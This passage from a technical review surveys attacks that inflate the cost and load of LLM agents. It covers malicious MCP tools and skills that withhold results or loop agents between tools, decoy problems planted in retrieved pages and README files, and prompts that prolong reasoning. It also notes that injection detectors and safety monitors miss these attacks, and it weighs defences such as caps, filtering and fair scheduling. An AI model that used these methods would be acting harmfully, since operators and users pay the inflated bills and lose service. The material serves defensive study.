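Retained text does not by itself keep an agent working. *Your Token Is Gone* tested this with tasks that made agents reject their own work for up to 50 rounds. Without the condition that caused the rejections, the agents finished within two rounds at under 1% of the original cost, even though the host still retained the context. The attacker in these tests controlled the conversation, which gave them more access than someone who only supplies a document.

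A document can still prolong a run by influencing the agent's decisions. The static texts that Xu and colleagues tested roughly doubled the number of steps in two cases. If such a text extended the 30-call example to 60 calls, and the further returns were the same length, the total input would rise to about 3.8 times the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested only tools, so the $3.40 and the ratio of 14,293 are not estimates for a passive document. Their direct attack is the closest to one because its text does not react to the agent, but the tool could send more of that text after each call. A website can do something similar only if the agent keeps opening pages. The results on deletion and compression are more likely to apply to documents, because a host can treat a fetched page like any other tool return. The host can also shorten the page before the model first reads it. Anthropic's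 web fetch tool, for example, has a setting for the maximum number of tokens.

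## Tool calls that repeat without progress

A host that shortens pages may also cap the model's output, but an output cap applies to only one call at a time. If the cap is M tokens and the run has n calls, the total output can reach

O = n × M

An agent capped at 4,000 output tokens per call can write 200,000 tokens over 50 calls, which cost $4 on Opus 5.5 before input charges. Each call stays within the cap, so none looks unusual.

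Lowering the per-call output cap does not solve this. One attack described below drew an average of 57,255 output tokens per query. An agent needs at least 4 calls to write that much under a cap of 16,384 tokens, and 56 under a cap of 1,024. The output costs $1.15 to write in both cases, but the host resends earlier output with each call, so without caching the combined cost of writing and resending it rises from $1.49 to $7.44. A low cap still makes a single overlong answer cheaper and forces the attacker to keep the agent running for longer.

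The formula for a chain of references also applies to repeated calls. If the agent has a 0.9 probability of making another call after each one returns, a run averages 10 calls, and at 0.99 it averages 100.

### Cues that keep an agent calling

A model's only evidence of a tool's progress is usually the text the tool returns, so false progress reports can cause the model to keep calling the tool. The cues that prolong a run are hard to ban because legitimate tools produce them too.

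The simplest way to get an agent to repeat a tool call is to show it apparent progress. Search results arrive in pages, and long jobs report how much is complete, so an agent has a good reason to call again when the page number or percentage rises. A malicious tool can raise the number without doing any work. *OverServe* (2026) examines whether a tool's description can also lead agents to check a status repeatedly. Agents passed the task's checks in all 24 runs of each attack that worked through a tool, compared with 16 of 24 runs of another method. An operator who looked only at the success rate would have missed the tool attacks.

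A tool can also reject the agent's input and request a correction, as legitimate tools do when a date has the wrong format. The model then tries to correct the input. If the tool does not count rejected attempts as progress, the agent can repeat one step many times, and each attempt produces a long output if the required input is long.

An error that looks temporary can lead the agent to repeat the call. This often works, since an overloaded server may answer a second later. Many programs also retry automatically before reporting the failure to the model. Retries in different layers multiply. If the network library makes three attempts for each request, the host makes three attempts for each tool call, and the model requests the call three times, the tool receives 27 requests. The model's provider bills for only three calls, but a tool with a per-request fee may charge for all 27.

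An output cap can cause a model to repeat a failed tool call. If the cap cuts off a tool request, the host can't carry it out and may send back an error. The model may then write the same overlong request again.

Tool outputs can also send an agent back and forth between tools. A search tool's output might include a recommendation to call a checking tool, whose output includes a recommendation to search again. Each recommendation is plausible, and a host that looks for identical consecutive calls may miss the loop because the tool changes every time.

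### A server that withholds its result

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses both progress cues and requests for correction. The attacker runs an MCP server that the agent calls as a normal part of its task. The attacker can change the descriptions of the tool's inputs and the text the tool returns, but not the model, the host or the user's question. The server withholds its result until the agent has completed a series of steps, each requiring a long tool request, and it rejects shortened requests. After the last step, it returns the correct result, so the agent can still complete the user's task.

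The researchers tested six models on 464 queries from two tool-use benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL, and capped output at 16,384 tokens per call. The table shows the average output per query on BFCL and how often the models solved the task.

| Model | Normal output | Output under attack | Factor | Solved normally | Looped and solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
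| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed 32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |

On ToolBench, the factors ranged from 66 for Seed 32B to 483 for Mistral Large. On both benchmarks, every model's average output under attack was at least 3.5 times the cap for one call.

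As in DoW-Bench, the highest factor is largely due to a small baseline. Mistral Large wrote fewer tokens under attack than any other model in the table. The factor also excludes input tokens. Suppose a normal query takes two calls with 2,000 input tokens each, while the attacked query takes six tool requests and a final answer, each with the same 2,000 input tokens plus all earlier output. At Opus 5.5's prices without caching, the cost rises from about 1.8 cents to $2.00, a factor of about 110 instead of 658.

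The last column of the table counts only runs in which the agent went through the loop and solved the task. Across both benchmarks, these rates were 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points below the normal success rates. The actual loss of accuracy may be smaller, since the column excludes runs in which the agent avoided the loop and solved the task. Even so, accuracy could be called "almost unchanged" for only some of the models.

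Zhou and colleagues also measured the load on the server's hardware. For Llama 3.3 70B on ToolBench, energy use rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours, a factor of 561, and the factors for the other models were mostly in the hundreds. The KV cache normally filled less than 1% of the memory available to it, but under attack it peaked at between 35% and 74%. The attack also cut the speed of a harmless task running on the same server by about half on average, and in the worst case from 5,093 to 1,738 tokens per second.

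Control over the tool accounts for much of the effect. When the researchers kept the tool benign and added decoy problems to the user's prompt instead, the models wrote at most 13,053 tokens on average, less than the cap for one call. Repeating the decoys over six tool calls raised this to at most 15,426. Simple hand-written text on the malicious server led the models to write between 32,853 and 71,032 tokens.

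Common filters rarely caught the attack. A statistical filter rated the tool's text no more unusual than ordinary tool descriptions. The models' own checks and two safety models that read the whole run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Safety models look for harmful content, but these runs contained only a tedious procedure.

The experiment used a simulated agent with fixed tool results and queries that needed a single tool. The simulator isolates the attack well but leaves out other tools an agent could use to shorten the work.

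### Tools that lead back to each other

An attacker can also create a loop with tools that contribute nothing to the task. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds 14 such tools, spread over three MCP servers, to an agent's normal set. Some require repeated confirmation, some take the agent through stages of checking and back to the start, and others add side tasks. The attacker controls the tools' descriptions and what they return, but the agent decides whether to call them.

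One test used Qwen-Code, a coding assistant that developers rely on for real work, with a normal set of 44 tools. The researchers chose seven programming problems that all five models could solve without additional tools, and ran each configuration five times. The table shows the average total of input and output tokens.

| Model | Normal tokens | With the 14 tools | Token factor | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
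| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 7.1 |

At Opus 5.5's normal input price, 33.8 million tokens would cost at least $135. A few problems dominate these averages. GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens on one of the seven problems, about half of its total and 971 times its normal use. Several runs exhausted their budgets without producing an answer.

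Those budgets hardly restricted n. The host allowed 1,000 turns per session and chains of up to 20 tool calls per turn, or 20,000 tool calls in principle.

In a simpler agent with 100 normal tools, the largest factor was 14.6. The effect on accuracy in that agent depended on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models kept 90% to 102% of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, three models' accuracy fell below 10%. Lee and colleagues suggest that tasks with many intermediate checks give a tool more chances to divert the agent.

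Giving the agent normal tools alongside the 14 attack tools did not weaken the attack. GLM-4.7's token factor on HumanEval rose from 7.6 to 14.6. The researchers also tried to shorten the model's reasoning by blocking words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce further reasoning. This did not prevent the loops, because it shortens individual steps but the attack adds more steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15.4 times as many tokens as normal on a set of mathematics problems.

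### An installed skill in OpenClaw

Agents that can write and run programs may find an easier way through a demanding procedure. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clawdrain* with an OpenClaw skill that combines instructions with a checking script. Like the server in *Beyond Max Tokens*, the script requires several long submissions before it releases the correct result. The attacker controls the skill's instructions and script but not the model. The researchers tested the attack at three strengths, using a complete OpenClaw installation and three commercially available models.

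| Model | Normal input | Input under attack | Input factor | Highest output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4 | 1,273 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1 | 5,333 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 3,667 |

The output stayed far below the 57,000 to 90,000 tokens in the simulator. Gemini first wrote the submissions itself, then switched to generating them with a script. DeepSeek used a script early on, so its input barely changed when the required text became 40 times as long. Most of the extra cost came from additional calls, because the host resent the accumulated context with each one. A real agent's other tools can therefore weaken an attack that depends on long output, but coordinating the steps still adds cost.

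Claude's most expensive run cost $1.01 instead of the usual $0.19 and did not return the expected result. The context filled up partway through, and the host had to compress it. An evaluation that counts only successful attacks would leave out this run, even though both the extra cost and the failure harmed the user. Dong and colleagues calculated costs at full input prices, but about 91% of the input in Gemini's most expensive setting came from the cache, so a user would have paid less than the stated $0.29.

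An earlier version of *Clawdrain* reported a factor of six to seven. The current version gives a range of 2.7 to 16.4 because it covers more models and attack strengths. Gemini's input factor at medium strength, 6.9, is close to the earlier figure. The factor also depends on the baseline. One successful Gemini run at the highest strength used 8.9 times as many tokens as its matched normal run, while the medians for the same setting give a factor of 16.4.

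The factors for the three attacks measure different things:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the factor counts | Baseline | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool's descriptions and returns | Output | Same queries with an honest server | 66 to 658 |
| Lee and colleagues, in Qwen-Code | 14 added tools | Input and output | Same problems without those tools | 5.5 to 142 |
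| Dong and colleagues | An installed skill and its script | Input | Comparable request without the attack | 2.7 to 16.4 |

Clawdrain's range is the most relevant to operators whose agents have a shell when a tool withholds a result. But Qwen-Code can also run shell commands, and its factors were much higher. A script can produce a long submission quickly, but it is less useful when each tool's return leads to a different tool.

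*Breaking Agents* (2025) is an earlier study of repeated actions. Zhou and colleagues describe its attack as one in which inputs cause repetitive or irrelevant actions, often making the task fail. A failed task gives the user a reason to investigate, but the user may not notice many unnecessary tool calls if the agent still returns the right answer.

Attackers who can only supply text have less control over the loop. For example, the two static texts about references that Xu and colleagues tested only about doubled the number of steps. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that Mobius Injection, in which one injected text leads an agent to repeatedly restart itself, increased the number of calls on a single machine by a factor of up to 51, though a typical document might have a smaller effect.

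### Finding unlimited loops in agent code

Many agents contain loops that could run for a long time even without a malicious tool. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 Python projects on GitHub for loops that repeat model calls, tool calls or other agent actions without an effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, examines the code without running it.

IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored text, loops and limits. This includes loops that a framework creates without any visible loop in the developer's own code. The program then connects these parts in a graph and searches it for cycles. It keeps a cycle if the agent can reach it and each round makes an expensive call or adds to the stored text.

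Next, IAL-Scan checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Suppose an inner agent stops after ten turns, but an outer loop restarts it whenever a checking step rejects the result. Each restart allows up to ten more turns, so the inner limit doesn't restrict the total. IAL-Scan also doesn't count a stopping condition as a firm limit if it depends on the model's output, because the model may never meet it. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, then filters out likely false alarms.

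The program found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74. Two researchers read the code for each one and confirmed 68 unlimited loops in 47 projects. The other six had limits that were hard to recognise, such as a framework's default setting, so 8.1% of the reports were false alarms. The researchers did not confirm each fault by running the loop, and a loop without a firm limit may still end quickly in practice.

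The number of missed loops is less certain. Two other methods based on language models found seven that IAL-Scan had overlooked, but Hou and colleagues ran these methods only on the 264 projects with candidates, not on the other 6,285. The filter also gave different results across three runs of the analysis, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops.

Of the 68 cases, 17 involved retries without a limit, the most common pattern. Another 16 were loops of tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents that had no limit on turns. In 65 cases, the loop could run up the bill for the model.

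LiteRAG, one of the projects, asks the model for a plan and tries again if the program cannot read the answer. It ignores the error and sets no limit on attempts. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. If the model returns an empty answer, the host adds a message asking for a proper one and calls the model again, so each failed attempt also lengthens the context. The frameworks offer limits on turns or iterations, but developers may leave them out or apply them to the wrong loop.

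### Triggering faults with generated prompts

Another way to find faults is fuzzing, which means running a program with many generated inputs and watching for failures. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues (USENIX Security Symposium, 2026), presents AgentDoS, a fuzzer that looks for prompts that exhaust an agent's memory or disk. The attacker is a user who can send prompts through the agent's public website.

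AgentDoS searches the agent's code for operations that store data and works out when the agent releases that data. Some agents release it after one exchange, some at the end of the session, and others never. A language model then writes prompts that should trigger these operations. AgentDoS runs the prompts, measures the resources they use, and modifies the most promising ones. It repeats prompts within a session or across new sessions, depending on how long the agent keeps the data, until the agent stops responding or the search ends.

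One tested agent could download files for literature reviews. It allowed about ten exchanges per session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, enough time for roughly 300 megabytes. But the files stayed on the disk after the session ended, so an attacker could open new sessions and fill 300 gigabytes with 1,000 downloads. The agent limited each session and download but not the total, a weakness similar to that of an output cap.

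Luo and colleagues found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 widely used open-source agents. Fifteen of the vulnerabilities have received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for public security faults. They report no false alarms and a recall of 94.7%, or two missed vulnerabilities out of 38. Because AgentDoS causes the failure, its results are stronger evidence of a practical fault than finding a cycle in the code. However, 16 of 20 is not an estimate of how many agents have unlimited tool-call loops, because an attack can exhaust a disk without one.

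### Attacks and accidents

Agents sometimes loop even when nobody is attacking them. Lee and colleagues saw this on difficult programming problems, so they restricted their main test to problems the models could solve. This isolates the effect of the added tools but leaves out tasks on which agents may already be prone to looping. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) describes agents that spend too long planning future steps and make little progress in their environment. Such agents may use many tokens while staying within a limit on tool calls.

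The same fault in the host can cause an accidental loop or allow an attack. A planner that retries every unreadable answer may loop when the model makes a formatting mistake. An attacker who knows about the fault can supply a document that makes such mistakes more likely. In the threat model of Hou and colleagues, the attacker can use ordinary inputs such as documents, web addresses and support tickets, without changing the code or the tools.

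The log can help an operator find the cause. If new calls usually follow an error message from the host, the operator should check the host's retry code. If they follow a message from a tool that more results are available, the operator can replace that tool with a trusted copy and repeat the run. If the agent then stops normally, it was probably reacting to the tool, but one repetition is weak evidence because run lengths vary.

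Tracing repeated calls to a tool does not prove an attack, even when the link is clear. A broken server that reports a temporary error forever can send the same text as a malicious one, and it costs the operator just as much. The operator can stop both by limiting calls, but needs to know the cause before trusting the tool again.

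## Long reasoning and long answers caused by retrieved text

One page can lead a model to write thousands of tokens before it answers, even if the agent never opens another page or calls another tool. A limit on the number of calls does not prevent this.

### When a model stops writing

For each output token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including a special end token. The server picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The call ends when the server picks the end token or the output reaches the cap. If the end token had the same probability q at every step, the output would average 1/q tokens. Reducing q from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 would lengthen the average output from 500 tokens to 5,000.

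A reasoning model's hidden reasoning can cost far more than its answer. On Opus 5.5, a 100-token answer costs 0.2 cents, while 7,000 reasoning tokens before it cost 14 cents. The model reasons longer when the text in its context seems to require more work, so anyone who can put a problem into the context can lengthen the reasoning.

### A decoy problem in a retrieved document

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrieved text can make a model reason for longer. The attacker can change a web page or project file that the application retrieves, but not the user's question or the model. They add a decoy problem unrelated to the question and a plausible reason for solving it. The added text barely affects the answer, but the model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning before answering the user's question.

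Problems that people find hard are not necessarily the best decoys. Three models averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a model rechecks its work more when it can verify many small steps than when it can't tell whether a step is right.

In the main experiment, the researchers added the same general-purpose decoy text to the documents for 350 questions from three datasets and tested nine models. FreshQA has questions about current facts and comes with long Wikipedia articles, SQuAD uses short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR requires several steps of inference from a story. The table shows the results for six of the models.

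| Model | FreshQA, normal reasoning tokens | FreshQA, under attack | FreshQA factor | SQuAD factor | MuSR murder mysteries factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 46 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 13 | 39 | 5 |
| Grok | 960 | 10,590 | 11 | 27 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 5 | 20 | 3 |

The factor of 46 is so large mostly because o1 needed only 160 reasoning tokens for an ordinary SQuAD question. Across all the datasets, the decoy added between 6,360 and 7,280 tokens to o1's reasoning. The decoy takes about the same amount of work whatever the user asks, so the number of added tokens is a better guide to the bill than the factor. At Opus 5.5's output price, the added tokens would cost 13 to 15 cents per question.

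The answers mostly stayed correct on factual questions. GPT-5's accuracy on FreshQA fell from 84% to 80%, while o1's rose from 91% to 95%. On the murder mysteries, eight of the nine models did worse under attack, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Each of these differences is based on few questions, but together they suggest that the decoy somewhat reduces accuracy when the user's own question needs careful reasoning.

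Text written to fit a particular page was stronger, raising the factor on GPT-5 from 6.4 with the general text to 24.2. Further optimisation raised it to 27.7, but the optimised text also left traces of the decoy in some answers. Whoever writes a page knows its contents and can realistically tailor the text to it. They also don't need to know which model will read the page. Text optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold, slightly more than text optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Transfer was less reliable between other models, and text optimised on o1-mini produced a factor of only 2.9 on o1.

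If the host keeps the page, the decoy appears in every later call, and the model may solve it again. The question-answering tests do not show how often that would happen.

### Coding agents and models of 2026

The current version of the study includes coding agents that read a poisoned README file, code file or skill file. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenCode on Kimi K2.6.

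| Agent | Tokens | Normal | README | Code file | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Output | 2,657 | 8,955 | 7,471 | 9,929 |
| Codex | Reasoning | 186 | 729 | 752 | 795 |
| Claude Code | Output | 2,495 | 6,464 | 5,314 | 10,545 |
| Claude Code | Reasoning | 225 | 319 | 253 | 622 |
| OpenCode | Output | 182 | 403 | 1,398 | 389 |
| OpenCode | Reasoning | 722 | 8,716 | 7,269 | 9,175 |

The finished programs passed all their tests in every condition. Reasoning grew most, by a factor of 12.7, for OpenCode with a poisoned skill file, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three agents because its reasoning grew least. But it wrote 2.6 times as much output with the poisoned README, because coding agents often write extra programs to solve the decoy. An operator who counted only reasoning tokens would miss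 most of that increase.

Newer models did not resist the attack better than older ones. GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack and the older o3-mini about 2,200, although both used about 560 on FreshQA without an attack. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. That comparison is weaker evidence because Fable 5 may also reason longer about ordinary questions. Images with distracting details had a smaller effect, with factors of 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for Kimi K2.6.

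A document can also prolong reasoning by contradicting itself. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) added one document per question to a collection that a system searches before it answers. Each document made a general claim and gave detailed evidence that contradicted it, and the models spent their reasoning trying to reconcile the two. On 200 questions from each of two datasets, five commercial models used 5.3 to 24.7 times as many reasoning tokens as usual. GPT-5.1 went from 447 to 3,376 tokens on one dataset and from 970 to 5,164 on the other. Qwen-Plus reached an average of 70,575, which would cost $1.41 per question at Opus 5.5's output price.

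Accuracy rose in every case, from 72% to 81% for GPT-5.1 on the first dataset. Each document was written for its question and probably supplied facts that the ordinary search results lacked. To write such a document, the attacker has to anticipate the question and needs test access to the system to refine the text, which is more work than adding one general decoy to many pages. However, a filter that looks for an unrelated task won't detect these documents.

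An independent test of the decoy method had mixed results. *RECUR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a modified version of OverThink on 20 school mathematics questions, with the attack text in the prompt, as a comparison for its own attack. The modified OverThink raised average reasoning from 752 to 3,735 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 649 to 3,942 on o1 at its high effort setting. It had little effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models, and a third open model reasoned less than usual.

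### Attacks that need control of the prompt

The attacks in this part come from a user who writes the whole prompt. They show how much load long outputs can put on a server, but not how much load an attacker could cause through text on a web page.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a short prompt that makes a particular model write as much as possible, using only the length of the model's answers as feedback. It found such prompts for commercial models for between a few cents and about half a dollar. The researchers ran the damaging part of the test on their own servers. On a machine with four older consumer graphics cards, ten prompts a minute were enough to make requests fail. Each prompt took about four minutes to process, so some 40 requests overlapped before the first was finished. After about 80 prompts, the stored keys and values filled the memory and requests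 began to fail. Across the tests, throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal and waiting times grew up to a hundredfold. These figures apply to small self-hosted services, since a large commercial provider has far more capacity.

The prompts had little effect on unrelated models, which mostly wrote fewer than 800 tokens in response. The prompts worked much better on models trained on the same set of example answers.

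RECUR makes a model repeat its own reasoning in a loop. Each repetition makes another more likely, so the model may never output the end marker. An attacker needs access to an open model's token probabilities to build the prompt, but the finished prompt also works on closed models. On a model with 14 billion parameters, average reasoning length grew 11.69-fold, from 521 to 6,089 tokens, with the whole context limited to about 16,000 tokens. Throughput on the three open models fell by 87% to 91%, partly because only an eighth as many requests fitted into memory at once.

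Wang and colleagues obtained that factor at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the server picks tokens. At a temperature of 1, the same model averaged only 1,412 reasoning tokens, because random choices tend to break the loop. A service that samples at random should therefore be less exposed than the main result suggests.

Long requests can also take up a large share of a server if they are rare. If a fraction f of requests each need k times the normal computing time, their share of the total is

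share = f × k / (f × k + 1 − f)

Liu, Wang and colleagues (*ReasoningBomb*, 2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that drew six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary ones. If 10% of requests are malicious, that factor gives them 40% to 44% of the total load. The paper's simulation, with a cap of 32,000 tokens, put their share at 64.3%, which implies that malicious requests took about 16 times as long as the others. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1, however, it lengthened the model's reasoning by less than 20%.

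Earlier attacks were designed to make models give long answers. According to Liu and colleagues, Engorgio adjusted a prompt to make the end marker less probable, which required access to the model's internals and produced gibberish, while AutoDoS refined long prompts step by step based on the target model's responses.

### The ceiling learned in training

Models used to fall far short when asked for very long text. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 125 requests for repetition, counting, recursive patterns, long articles and long programs. Some requests were for 16,000 words or lines, but the average output stayed below 2,000 tokens. They traced this limit to fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from example answers, because a model rarely writes an answer longer than those examples.

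They tested the explanation by fine-tuning GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which contained a long repetition. The longer that example was, the more the model wrote when asked to repeat something. With an example of maximum length, its average output on such requests rose from 489 tokens to the cap of 16,384, while ordinary answers stayed about as long as before. This attack requires control over the training data, which someone who only writes a document does not have. Current reasoning models have been trained on much longer texts, so they can write longer outputs. Li and colleagues found that ThinkTrap failed on many older models, such as Llama 2, because their outputs could not be long enough.

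Even without a learned ceiling, the cap limits what a model can write when someone asks it to carry out nested definitions by hand. If the full pattern has s × bᵈ tokens and the cap is M, the model writes at most

min(s × bᵈ, M)

tokens in one call. The five-level example with 2 million tokens would stop after 128,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a sixth level would add nothing. The model may also stop much earlier and describe the rest of the pattern. A parser, by contrast, follows the definitions to the end unless it has a limit of its own. Exceeding the cap takes further calls, or a tool that performs the expansion and returns the text.

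### Lower caps and reasoning budgets

A cap on output tokens usually covers the reasoning and the answer together. If the model reaches the cap while working on the decoy, the operator pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. At Opus 5.5's price, a 4,000-token cap would reduce the output cost of o1's average attacked FreshQA question from 14 cents to 8, but the user would have to ask again.

A cap on reasoning tokens low enough to stop most of the attacks would also make hard legitimate questions fail, since it would leave little room for anything harder than school mathematics. Reasoning length varies widely even on easy questions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, o1 at high effort averaged 649 reasoning tokens on 20 school mathematics questions, but one question took 3,089. The decoy raised the average to 3,942.

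Even with a cap of 256 tokens, the small ThinkTrap server still slowed down, and it stayed stable only at 128. But ten requests a minute at 256 tokens each amount to just 43 tokens per second. Ten ordinary users with answers of that length would presumably have slowed the server too, so the result is better evidence of the hardware's limits than of how well caps work.

Some providers let developers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. Kumar and colleagues compared three settings on o1:

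| Effort | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14.3 |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 9.7 |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 12.6 |

Under attack, the low-effort setting used half as many tokens as the high-effort setting, but it did not reduce the factor by which the attack increased token use. The setting only guides the model, so a decoy can still prolong the reasoning. A server-enforced reasoning budget would set a firm limit and could reserve tokens for the answer. A model that reached the limit would have to answer from unfinished reasoning, which is likely to worsen answers most on hard questions.

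Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text, so that a retrieved page can't increase it. This works less well when the difficulty lies in the document. For example, "Does the warranty cover water damage?" sounds easy, but the answer may depend on three exclusions and a definition in an appendix.

### Filtering and paraphrasing retrieved text

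Kumar and colleagues tested three injection detectors, but none flagged the decoys, which contain nothing harmful. They then either had a model rewrite the retrieved text or had GPT-4o keep only the parts relevant to the question. The table shows the results on MuSR.

| Defence | Decoy text | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | – | 540 | 60% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% |
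| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

With the general text, the filter seems to have kept the decoy and discarded the story. With the tailored text, it removed the extra reasoning but also halved accuracy to 30%, although the paper's discussion gives 40%. An attacker who weaves the decoy into important facts can prevent the filter from removing one without the other. Paraphrasing did better than filtering on both reasoning length and accuracy with the general text. A decoy is unlikely to have raised accuracy from 60% to 100%, so the sample was probably very small, and the differences between the defences are uncertain.

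Filtering is risky for questions like those in MuSR even without an attack. A detail in a murder mystery may become relevant only when combined with two others, and a filter that judges each passage against the question can discard it. Paraphrasing keeps more of the content but may lose exact wording, which matters in a warranty or a contract.

A model that screens documents also uses tokens on each one, and a long or difficult document can make it use too many. Paraphrasing is particularly expensive because the model has to rewrite the whole text. On Opus 5.5, paraphrasing an average web page of 2,500 tokens costs 6 cents, and paraphrasing the four warranty pages costs 24 cents, which is more than the ordinary run costs. If a decoy adds 14 cents, paraphrasing every page with that model saves money only if more than about 43% of pages contain one. A smaller model would lower this threshold.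 A filter that only lists the passages to keep writes far less, so most of its cost is the one cent for reading the page.

### Monitoring and sharing the server

The model's operator can also monitor its output as it is generated. Li and colleagues stopped requests whose output repeated the same four-token sequences too often. This delayed their server's collapse by only a few dozen prompts, because ThinkTrap's long outputs vary their wording. Checking every output also slowed the service from the start. Decoys that lead to ordinary calculation would be at least as hard to catch this way. A monitor that reads the reasoning could detect when it is unrelated to the user's question, but only the provider can run such a monitor when the reasoning is hidden.

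Sharing the processors more evenly worked better. Li and colleagues let each request produce about 1,024 tokens before it had to wait for the others, which kept the service available under attack from one user. Legitimate requests with long reasoning took longer because the server kept interrupting them, and several attackers at once could still create a long queue. The method shortens other users' waits, but it doesn't save money for an operator who pays by the token, because the model still generates the same text.

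## How the damage is measured

How effective an attack or defence appears depends on the measure. For example, a defence may shorten waiting times without reducing the bill. The table compares nine common measures.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | All text the model receives, including retained text | The lower price of cached tokens and the higher price of output |
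| Output tokens | Tool requests, reasoning and answers | The cost of sending earlier text again |
| Money at list price | Input and output in one unit | Cache discounts |
| Money after caching | Something close to the real bill | The load on the server |
| Time to answer | The user's wait | The bill |
| Energy | The work done by the operator's own machines | Charges for a rented model |
| KV cache use | Memory that other requests cannot use | How long the memory stays occupied, if only the peak is reported |
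| Throughput left for others | Harm to other users | The bill |
| Task success | Whether the user got the right result | Everything the result cost |

### Tokens, money and load

Providers report token counts for every call, but these counts are a poor measure of cost. In the Kimi K3 runs analysed in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because nearly all the input came from the cache and was billed at a lower rate. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing text.

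Measures of load depend on the hardware. In the BFCL test by Zhou and colleagues, Mistral Large wrote 658 times its normal output, and energy use rose 535-fold, from 4.24 to 2,270 watt-hours. A harmless task on the same server, which had eight Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, lost only 39% of its speed. ThinkTrap cut throughput to about 1% of normal, but on four older consumer graphics cards, so the larger slowdown does not show that it is the stronger attack.

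Studies also measure delay differently. Li and colleagues report a hundredfold delay for ThinkTrap, measured as the time until a request receives its first token, which includes queueing behind the attacker's requests. Lee and colleagues timed whole runs of the attacked agent.

KV cache use is more informative as a share of memory than as a factor of increase. In the ToolBench test on Mistral Large, with 25 queries running at once, peak use rose from 0.4% to 73.9%. The danger to other requests depends on the 26% that remained free, which the 185-fold increase doesn't show.

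### Four factors from one run

Amplification factors have different numerators and denominators, so a larger factor doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Suppose an agent looks up an order through a malicious tool that demands three long submissions before returning the result. The host keeps all earlier text, and costs are based on Opus 5.5's list prices.

| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Total so far |
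|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | $0.010 | $0.010 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 2,000 | $0.052 | $0.062 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 2,000 | $0.064 | $0.126 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 2,000 | $0.076 | $0.202 |
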